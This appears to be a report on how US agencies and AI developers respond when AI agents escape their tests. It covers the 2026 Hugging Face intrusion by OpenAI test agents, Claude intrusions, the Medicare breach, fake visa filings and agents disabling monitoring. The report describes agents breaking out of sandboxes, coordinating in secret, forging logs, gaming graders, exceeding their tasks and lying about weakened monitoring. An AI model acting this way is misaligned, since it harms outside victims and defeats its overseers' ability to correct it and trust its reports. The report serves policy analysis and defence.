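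If a developer reported that an AI agent it was testing had broken into a hospital chain's computers, the FBI would lead the investigation. Its warrants and subpoenas would give it the strongest legal means of getting the developer's logs. However, federal hacking law is aimed mainly at people who break in intentionally, so prosecutors might find nobody to charge.

CISA would help the hospitals secure their systems. It can give binding orders to civilian federal agencies, but it mostly has to ask companies to cooperate.

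The NSA and CAISI would be more useful to engineers trying to understand the agent. The June 2026 executive order on AI security makes CISA, the Treasury and the NSA jointly responsible for setting up classified tests of AI models, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. CAISI leads evaluations of early versions of models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, under an agreement described in giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. If the escaped model came from one of these companies, CAISI's staff might already have worked with it. They could help find out whether the behavior recurs and whether other developers' models do the same thing.

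The national cyber director has no responders to send but can bring agencies and companies together. In the spring of 2026, for example, the director's office led the first calls with technology companies about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, joined some of those calls, but two people familiar with the response told Axios that CISA had played a secondary role.

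If a developer refused to help, the administration could try other kinds of pressure. Emil Michael, the Defense Department's under secretary for research and engineering, has threatened to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that do not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Export controls, which restrict what a company can supply to foreign customers, could cost a developer a great deal of money. But they would be poorly suited to an emergency, because blocking foreign sales does not stop an agent that is already running. Michael also could not impose them alone, because the Commerce Department administers most controls on commercial technology.

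In June the government made Anthropic withdraw two models over a jailbreak, but those models were already on the market. The dispute did not settle which official could order a developer to shut down an agent during an internal test.

### What the White House accord says about incidents

The administration first tried a voluntary agreement to get developers to control their own agents. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is one page long, plus a signature page. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but declined to sign.

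Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks for companies that train and deploy the most capable models:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and after release.
- An internal team checks that the controls and monitoring work and that somebody fixes the problems they find.
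- An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls independently.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company repairs any faults.

The signers agreed that companies should ensure their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. If an agent escaped, a company following the accord would investigate, fix the cause and tell its board. But the commitments Mascellino lists do not include telling the government, the victim or the public. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which could eventually cover reporting.

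Nobody can enforce the accord. It has no penalties or timetable, and Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) points out that the accord refers vaguely to possible future laws or regulations. The signers and the administration also disagreed about how much it had achieved. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start," while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

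The accord would still help an investigation if companies carried it out properly. An outside auditor's earlier report could show whether engineers had known about the weakness that let an AI agent escape, and a board committee would have reason to ask why nobody had fixed it. But without a duty to report, government responders might never learn that an incident had happened.

### The Super Intelligence Force

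On October 4, five days after the signing, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in a social media post. He told it to coordinate the federal effort to keep America ahead in AI and to "protect the interests, and improve the lives, of all Americans" (quoted in ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). Incident response was at most one part of this assignment.

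Clayton chairs the task force, and Michael is a vice chair. The other two leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office. All four answer to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Stan reported that the task force had no statutory authority or budget when Trump announced it, so it has to work through the powers and staff of its members' agencies.

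The task force's first action was to warn developers. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that Anthropic prompted the warning by disclosing that a model it was testing had submitted visa applications on a live State Department website. The task force's leaders said developers must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm, and that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility."

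They addressed the warning to "all SI companies," so it applied to Microsoft and Amazon as well as to the accord's signers. It also asked for more than the signers had promised. But the task force cannot fine a company for reporting late. Only an agency with its own legal powers could impose a punishment.

On October 15 the task force held its first official meeting and adopted its charter. This started a 120-day window to work out how the government should handle AI, which ends on February 12, 2027, if every calendar day counts. The task force also commissioned a report on AI risks from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability."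 Agent escapes fit most naturally under model control, although an escape that damaged a power company would also concern infrastructure.

The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force assigned Clayton and Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, to run a working group on the White House accord. Cairncross has since left, and Clayton is filling his post.

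Michael's assignment matters most for incident response. He is designing a system through which developers would give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. It would cover more than California or New York will require, since a developer might report a jailbreak before it had hurt anyone. If the system works, a developer would probably use it first to report the hospital break-in. Michael's staff would then have to alert the FBI and CISA quickly, because the hospitals would need help that night.

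The task force discussed reporting again on November 12. Michael described progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). Members also considered how infrastructure companies could report attacks and vulnerabilities "without fear of legal consequences." The administration had good reason to hurry because, according to Reuters, developers had often disclosed agent breakouts weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. As of early December, the reporting system does not appear to be operating.

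Ferguson's position could make developers reluctant to use the task force. The FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the nonprofit AI evaluator METR over agents that escaped from test environments. A developer that sent the task force a frank account of an escape would want to know whether the FTC could read it and use it in a case.

Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article on a software company's website, says the task force is urging agencies to limit regulatory liability for AI companies that report critical incidents. Such a limit would address part of the concern, but Reuters reported only a discussion of options, and those were for infrastructure companies.

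### Why CISA's absence matters

None of the task force's four leaders runs an agency that routinely helps utilities or hospitals with their security. CISA does this work, but it has been missing from public discussions of the task force. Experts quoted in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) warned that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

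If an escaped agent reached the control system of a small water utility, somebody would have to know whom to call, what equipment the utility used and which other utilities had bought the same equipment. CISA has regional staff who work with such operators. Intelligence analysts might know more about foreign hackers but would be less help to an engineer trying to keep the pumps running.

Companies may also not know which part of the government to talk to. In May, an industry source told Axios that the cuts and uncertainty at CISA had made it harder to know who to share threat intelligence with. The source added that CISA's employees no longer seemed as free to work with companies or coordinate with other agencies. One anonymous source is weak evidence, but the task force has since added another possible point of contact.

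The administration has publicly described the effort as a shared one. White House spokesperson Liz Huston said the administration was taking a "whole-of-government approach" to digital infrastructure (Sabin, 2026, *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment*). In June, after Trump signed his executive order on AI security, Andersen said CISA was ready to play a leading role in carrying it out, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The order calls for helping state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools for defense.

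CISA is still working on AI. On October 16, the day after the task force's first meeting, it joined NIST and the NSA in publishing the voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of advanced models (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

The guidance shows that CISA still has people who understand the problem, and that other agencies still include it in technical work. But responding to an escape that had reached dozens of companies would take many more people at once than the few specialists who can help write guidance over several months.

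### Staff, money and leaders

CISA has lost more than a thousand employees since Trump returned to office, including many key experts in areas such as AI security, according to Cybersecurity Dive. *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026) puts the loss at roughly a third of the workforce. By these figures, CISA had at least 3,000 employees before the cuts and somewhat more than 2,000 after.

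CISA is trying to rebuild. By late November, about 400 candidates were going through hiring or security clearance, and Andersen planned to hire at least 600 more, according to Sabin. If all 1,000 joined and nobody else left, CISA would return to roughly its earlier size, but recovering the experience would take longer. A new analyst may be very good at examining malicious software but will not know the security staff at a particular utility. CISA will also probably have to compete with AI companies for anyone who understands how models fail.

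The budget may not support this growth. The administration asked Congress to cut CISA's funding by $495 million, and Congress reduced the cut to around $300 million. For fiscal year 2027, the administration has proposed about $2.49 billion, $386 million below the 2025 level, according to Congressional Research Service figures cited by McKay. The Brennan Center puts the proposed cut at $700 million, perhaps because it measured from a different starting point.

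Congress has not settled the matter, and a temporary funding law expires on December 11. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told McKay that the new hiring was "not durable" while the administration was proposing deeper cuts. He said those cuts would eliminate most or all of CISA's remaining field operations that help infrastructure operators.

CISA has already cut some of that help. In late August, it ended six types of free security assessment that its regional staff had offered to infrastructure operators. CISA said it was removing redundant services, but it was also short of people and money. The change probably matters most to small organizations. James Lewis, a researcher at the Center for European Policy Analysis, told McKay that many local water systems have about a dozen employees, one of whom handles cybersecurity in his spare time. A utility like that can hardly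 replace a free assessment with a private consultant, and without an assessment it may not learn that an intruder or an escaped AI agent could reach its pumps.

Lewis also told McKay that CISA was no longer functional. That seems too strong, since CISA's November alert described numerous recent incidents in which it had helped victims of attackers using AI agents. The evidence better supports the narrower concern that CISA can still respond to individual incidents but may struggle with several large ones at once. *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's October strategy also sets a yearlong schedule for reviewing its capabilities. Utilities may therefore have to wait well into 2027 to learn which services will last.

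CISA has also had no Senate-confirmed director since Trump returned to office. His nominee, Palantir's security chief Mike LoSapio, faces opposition from both parties, though CISA says he has the technical expertise and leadership for the job. The Office of the National Cyber Director has also shrunk, and Trump plans to nominate Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to lead it. A senior administration official told Sabin that Clayton intends to stay only until the Senate confirms her.

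In the meantime, Clayton's three positions may have some advantages, since his duties in them overlap and he can draw on the intelligence agencies, the task force and the cyber director's office without negotiating with three different leaders. But in an AI emergency, he would have to run the response while overseeing the country's intelligence agencies. A former CISA official told Sabin that the change could concentrate more authority in the White House. Another former official complained that constant turnover had left the country with "no cyber leadership team in place."

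Reliable current figures for CAISI's budget and headcount are hard to find, which makes its capacity harder to judge. CAISI can schedule its pre-release evaluations with each developer, but if a model escaped, its testers might have to drop other work to find out within hours whether a released model could behave the same way.

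## What happened when AI agents escaped their operators' tests in 2026?

Federal agencies appear to have done little in the best-documented agent escape of 2026, because Hugging Face and OpenAI handled almost all of it themselves. Between July 11 and 13, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected the intruders, shut them out and announced the break-in on July 16, but did not know who was responsible. OpenAI did not realize until July 20 that the intruders were its models.

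After this incident, OpenAI and Anthropic searched their records for similar events and found several more, including one from January. The organizations they contacted had generally noticed nothing.

### How the Hugging Face intrusion unfolded

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well an agent can find and exploit flaws in software. To measure the models' full capabilities, OpenAI ran them without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. The agents worked in sandboxes, or isolated environments, with no direct internet access. However, they could install software through an internal package server that fetched files from the internet, and they escaped by exploiting flaws in that server.

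Two models took part. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to customers. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release.

Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves a note on the package server asking other agents for a missing file. Others start using the server as a message board |
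| About May 26 | Agents reach the internet through the server. An OpenAI team sees some of this activity |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff advise that the test does not need to stop |
| July 4–7 | The agents' activity crashes the server. OpenAI finds signs of a takeover, rebuilds the server and resumes testing |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
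| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| July 17 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to agents attacking its own research systems |
| July 20 | The two companies discover that they are investigating the same incident |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role |
| August 26 | OpenAI and a team of outside investigators publish separate reports |

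OpenAI's staff saw the first warning signs more than six weeks before the intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted a clearer warning, an alert on June 27. Responders traced suspicious network scanning to the ExploitGym agents and recognized that the agents were using the package server as a message board and a way to move around the network, but still let the test continue.

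OpenAI had another chance in early July. After the server crashed, responders found an administrator account that nobody had authorized, took the server offline and fixed the flaw they knew about. But the managers in charge of incident response did not realize how significant the messages between agents were. Testing resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on July 8.

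OpenAI acknowledged that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also said its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the intrusion. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it after learning what to look for.

Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimated that about 1,200 agents had used the board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

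The agents chose Hugging Face because they inferred that it might host material related to their test. They found login credentials that some of its users had accidentally exposed online, then uploaded datasets built to make Hugging Face's servers reveal secrets and run commands. They went from running code in one part of the system to having administrator access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours. July 11 was a Saturday, and Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day.

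### Who noticed first?

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, through a combination of signals in its security software, which uses a language model to sort alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the attacker as an autonomous agent system running on an unknown model. Hugging Face thought the attacker might be using either a jailbroken commercial model or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It did not suggest that an AI developer had lost control of a test.

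OpenAI found its own part in the attack almost by chance. On July 19 it investigated an alert about agents attacking its research systems. One group of agents active that day, running on a different unreleased model, had found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to the package server.

OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in an online account that the agents had used for storage. When they contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials replaced, they learned that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the storage account and the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. Willison (2026) reconstructed this exchange in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference.

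OpenAI therefore learned what had happened nine days after its agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and a week after the intrusion ended. People familiar with the investigation gave a similar account in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the "anomalous activity internally." This was true of the activity on OpenAI's own network, but Hugging Face had already found and stopped the intrusion on its own servers.

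### Containment, losses and the federal role

Hugging Face closed the flaws that the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. While stopping the intrusion, it also recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside server they had been using as a base, according to the company's later timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The defenders may have had some luck, since Wijk and colleagues found that many agents' runs ended early on July 12, for reasons the researchers could not determine, and that the attack wound down afterward.

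OpenAI began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the July 19 alert. Early on July 20, its responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 software repositories that agents had used for messages. They also blocked ExploitGym from running and, at first, cut off all outgoing network access from the research environment. By July 23, staff had reported that every job using the family of research models was off, but on July 29 OpenAI found and shut down one more version.

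The agents did less damage than their access would have allowed. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected to the tests, along with some operational records about searches. It found no tampering with public models or with the software it distributes. OpenAI reported that the agents also downloaded four private code repositories and took credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, internal network and messaging system. The agents also used customers' accounts on other online services. OpenAI said its own customers' data was unaffected.

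Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and sources told iTnews that the FBI knew about it before OpenAI recognized its own role. In their accounts, neither company mentions help from CISA, the NSA or CAISI. OpenAI instead credits its outside lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood Research.

Security expert Bruce Schneier asked why the government was not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. He compared the incident to the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that spread across the early internet. The comparison is imperfect because Robert Morris deliberately released his program onto the internet, while OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off it.

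### Why Hugging Face's responders used a Chinese model

Hugging Face needed to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions to find out what the intruders had done. Its responders first sent this evidence to leading commercial models. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the evidence was full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the filters could not distinguish investigators from hackers.

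The responders switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own computers, so no stolen credentials had to leave the company. The model helped them decipher most of the code that the agents had encrypted and finish the analysis in hours, when it would normally take days.

A response team that relies on commercial AI could therefore lose its main analytical tool during an emergency. Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose and vet in advance a model they can run themselves, though it did not argue for weaker safeguards.

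Defenders can also get approval from a commercial provider in advance. OpenAI has a program that gives vetted defenders access to its models for security work, and OpenAI let Hugging Face join after the incident. But a team using such a program has to send its evidence to the provider, whose own agents might be the intruders, as they were here. A local model avoids this problem but requires powerful computers and people who can run them, which Hugging Face had and most hospitals and water utilities lack. An organization whose rules forbid Chinese models would need another open-weight model capable of the same work.

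### The intrusions Anthropic found in its own records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check whether its own models had done anything similar. On July 23, it began the review and stopped its hacking tests. After searching 141,006 test runs, it found that Claude models had broken into three organizations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

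The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent breaks into a fictional company's machine to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic wrote in its instructions that there was no internet access, but there was, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that built the exercises. The models left the exercise through this connection, which neither company knew was open, so they did not have to break out of a sandbox as OpenAI's models had.

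- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, and it continued after recognizing that the company was real.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in PyPI, the public library for the Python programming language. Fifteen real systems ran it in about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
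- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic tried to notify the three organizations on July 27 but initially reached only two, neither of which had noticed the intrusion. PyPI's security systems had automatically removed the malicious package, but the removal did not lead anyone to Anthropic.

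The first search missed a set of test runs. In August, while preparing records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth intrusion. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems in January after it was unable to abort its task. By the time Anthropic disclosed this intrusion on September 9, it had scanned roughly 481 million records and found no others of similar severity.

Anthropic's review did not cover tests that other organizations ran. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on August 4 that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during one of the institute's tests. In that case, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

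### The Medicare breach in Australia

On June 18, an OpenAI agent got into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, by finding a way to run commands on the server without a password. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent accessed public and non-public files. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been compromised.

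OpenAI found the activity in mid-August while reviewing older tests because of the Hugging Face incident. It did not tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until September 10, when it emailed a public inbox. OpenAI later said that it had wanted to finish investigating first, but that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

The Australian government also caused delays. Staff checked the inbox once a day and read the email on September 11, but the agency did not alert the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles national cyber defense, until September 15. It did not ask OpenAI for details until September 22. These dates come from Guardian reporting summarized in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also describes the government's delays, based on officials' emails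 and texts.

### Visa applications and weakened monitoring

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious behavior during tests and everyday work at the company. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic did not name the organizations involved, partly at their request.

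Claude submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The department had not processed any of them when they came to light. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's AI Model Triggers White House Crackdown After Filing 20 Visas* (2026) reported that the model had also falsely reported a homicide to Philadelphia authorities. Anthropic said it had notified every government agency involved and briefed the White House. Its disclosure prompted the task force's warning to developers.

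These actions did far less damage than the Hugging Face intrusion, but they could still waste responders' time. A consular officer cannot easily tell that an applicant does not exist, and police may investigate a murder that never happened.

OpenAI has also published many smaller cases. On July 20, the day before it disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach, it said it had paused an unreleased model that had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June, Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). This total reflects only what OpenAI looked for and chose to publish.

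On October 20, OpenAI disclosed two more recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

### How long did it take to notice?

| Case | Who detected it? | Time from the event until the operator told those affected |
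|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face | 9 days |
| Anthropic's first three intrusions, from April on | Anthropic, in a review | Up to nearly 4 months |
| Anthropic's fourth intrusion, January | Anthropic, in a wider review | Between 6 and 9 months |
| Medicare portal, June | OpenAI, in a review | 84 days |
| Visa applications, May and August | Apparently Anthropic | At most about 5 months for the first and 10 weeks for the rest |
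| Weakened monitoring, disclosed in October | OpenAI | No outside victim reported |

Hugging Face was the only victim known to have detected the intrusion on its own. It is a technology company with AI-based detection, and the attack on it was unusually large. A smaller organization might never notice an intrusion by a single agent.

Most of the delay came before the operators knew anything had happened. OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents' role in the intrusion the same day it made the connection, and Anthropic sent its first notices three days after identifying its first three cases. In the Medicare breach, however, OpenAI took about eight weeks to find the breach and almost four more to report it. A strict reporting deadline would have shortened only the time between discovery and reporting.

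### Three kinds of misconduct

The cases involve three kinds of behavior that can occur separately or together.

The intrusions at Hugging Face, Medicare and the victims of Anthropic's agents **harmed outsiders against the operator's wishes**, as did the false visa applications. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wanted its agents to touch these organizations' systems.

**Some agents interfered with their operator's oversight**, most clearly in the October monitoring cases. The Hugging Face agents also tried to manipulate the software that scored their test. They looked for ways to edit or delete their records because they expected the software to read them to check whether the agents had solved each task honestly. During OpenAI's response on July 19, agents obtained credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool, although OpenAI does not report that they used the credentials to disable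 the tool.

**False reports to the operator.** The agent that weakened the monitoring denied doing so, and some of the Hugging Face agents created false records of their work. About 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained at least one successful forgery, in which the recorded command was not the one the agent had run. The forgeries they saw were all small. OpenAI said that none of the attempts it had observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. The two reports may describe different sets of logs, but an investigator would need to know which set to trust.

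The false homicide report does not fit this third category, because the model deceived the police, not its operator. Anthropic also said that Claude never tried to hide evidence in the four intrusions. Serious harm outside the company and lying to supervisors can therefore each occur without the other.

An agent's written reasoning can also mislead monitors even when it isn't forged. When Anthropic tested new monitoring software on the Mythos 5 case, some of it would have missed the attack because the model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation and the software treated this as true.

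### Overly persistent agents, or a warning of something worse?

One view is that the agents tried too hard to complete their tasks. OpenAI initially called its models "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that both companies' models seemed to be completing assigned tests, not pursuing goals of their own.

There is good evidence that the agents were responding to unusual conditions. The message board was mostly about tasks that no model had solved, and agents were more likely to join it when OpenAI let them reason for longer. When OpenAI reran the tests with the instructions and software that its customers use, the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some experiments. This suggests that ordinary users are much less likely to see such behavior.

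In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" and suggested that it could be the last warning.

The independent investigation supports this concern because it found much more organization than persistence alone would require. Hundreds of agents that were supposed to be isolated divided up the work, and one of them handed out hundreds of assignments. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Agents also joined the attack on Hugging Face after recognizing that it was outside their assignments. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring software worked so they could fool it, whereas both companies had described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers.

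Their investigation had limits. They spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI tools that they described as often unreliable, and missed a small part of the agents' communications. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they said the report noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. These limits make the exact counts uncertain, but the messages clearly show that the agents were cooperating.

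OpenAI also found that during training it had sometimes rewarded models for getting results by probing systems they were not supposed to touch, and that this behavior became more common as training went on. OpenAI had therefore partly taught its models the persistence that caused the trouble, and other developers who reward agents for finishing difficult tasks could make the same mistake.

In July, Anthropic described its own cases as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which a model doesn't behave as its developers intend. But by September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had shown biased reasoning by explaining away evidence that they were on the real internet. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The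 research model that had originally stopped by itself continued the attack in most replays.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30% of the time. Anthropic cautioned that these results might not carry over to real situations. Even 30% is a high rate for an agent with internet access.

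The two views are compatible. The evidence from the summer's intrusions favors the first view of the agents' motives, since neither company nor the outside investigators found that the agents had goals unrelated to their tests. But agents with narrow goals still broke into other companies, organized in secret and falsified records, so the lack of a larger goal is only partly reassuring. The October monitoring cases are harder to interpret. OpenAI said they might also reflect "benign" over-persistence, but it had no satisfying explanation for them.

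## Does cyber incident response fit an AI system acting against its operators?

Ordinary cyber incident response covers most of the work a developer must do when its AI agent acts against it. Engineers can still cut off accounts, save logs and rebuild damaged machines. The two biggest mismatches are that responders cannot patch a tendency the model learned in training, and that the company running the response is also the company whose system caused the incident.

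### A hypothetical case

In a hypothetical case, an AI developer uses a coding agent to maintain its internal software. The agent has its own account, which can read most of the company's files and change its logging system. While working on software tests, the agent copies a folder of confidential research data to an outside storage service and then deletes the log entries that show the copying, though nobody asked it to do either.

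If a criminal bought an engineer's password and did the same things from the engineer's account, the company would lose the same data and log entries, but its usual methods would work better against the criminal than against the AI system.

| Phase | What carries over to the agent | What needs changing | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Limited permissions, central logs | The inventory must include agents | Nothing important |
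| Detection | Alerts for deleted logs and unusual copying | Monitoring of reasoning and tool use | Looking for a false identity |
| Analysis | Working out what happened and how far it spread | Saving prompts, memory and the model version; examining training | Relying on evidence from outside the company |
| Containment | Disabling accounts, blocking the network | Stopping every copy of the model | Nothing, while the agent runs only on the developer's machines |
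| Eradication | Deleting hidden accounts, rebuilding machines | Retraining, restricting or retiring the model | Patching the cause |
| Recovery | Restoring systems from clean backups | Testing the model and bringing it back in stages | Assuming that the threat is outside |
| Review | Timeline, list of repairs | Reviewers whom the developer does not control | Leaving the developer to judge itself |

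### Preparation

Preparation for either case starts with a list of accounts and what each one can do. Companies usually have a good list of their employees, because somebody hires and pays them. But an engineer can start an agent in seconds, and the agent may keep its permissions long after the engineer has forgotten about it.

Robert Saul runs the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers respond to security incidents. He reported in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (2026) that the fastest teams had prepared better in three areas: managing the identities of software agents, collecting records in advance and making decisions about containment. They did not have more tools or more people.

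For the coding agent, the inventory should list the model version, the person responsible, the agent's tools, every system it can change and how to stop it. This list would have shown that the agent could edit the record of its own actions. Security teams already try not to give employees that ability, and their usual remedy of sending a second copy of the logs to a system out of reach also works for the agent.

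Each agent also needs its own credentials. According to OpenAI's technical report, many of the company's research jobs shared one credential for the package server that OpenAI's agents later took over. When hundreds of agents log in under one name, investigators have trouble telling which agent did what.

A developer can also influence what its agent will try to do, which it cannot do with a criminal. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026), which compares the year's escapes, recommends giving agents an approved way out of tasks they cannot finish, such as reporting that they are blocked or asking for help. Without one, a persistent agent keeps looking for a way to finish and is more likely to test the limits of its environment. Raftari also warns that a written instruction to stay within limits does not constrain an agent until engineers turn it into permissions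 and network rules.

### Detection

A login from an unfamiliar country or device may expose the criminal, who has to impersonate the engineer, and an analyst who is unsure can phone the engineer. These checks do not help with the agent, which logs in from the right machine with its own valid credentials and works at all hours.

*Beyond Zero* (2026), a paper on company security, gives the example of an imaginary agent called SalesGenie that has permission to read sales reports. When SalesGenie tries to open a secret planning document, the basic access check lets it through because the agent and the employee who prompted it both have valid identities and approved machines. A further check is based on how sensitive the document is and whether the employee's recent requests fit their job. If this check finds signs that someone is sending data out of the company, it can cut off access. In some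 cases only the security team can restore access, perhaps after interviewing the employee and a manager.

A check like this might catch the coding agent, since speeding up tests does not require sending research data to an outside service. It would also produce false alarms, because an agent repairing a test may have a good reason to open a folder it has never used. The deleted log entries are a better signal for both the agent and the criminal, because few tasks require deleting them.

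An agent often writes out its reasoning as it works, which gives defenders one advantage. OpenAI is extending its monitoring of this reasoning and aims to cover all work in which its models use tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the monitoring software flags something, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

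However, the Hugging Face and Mythos 5 cases showed that an agent's records and reasoning can mislead. Investigators should treat an agent's reasoning like a suspect's statement. They would have good reason to raise the alarm if the coding agent wrote about hiding the copying, but they should not close the case just because it wrote that the copying was a routine backup.

### Analysis

After a break-in, analysts ask who got in, how they did it and what else they touched. For the coding agent, the first two questions are easy to answer once someone traces the copying to its account, but finding out why it copied the data is much harder.

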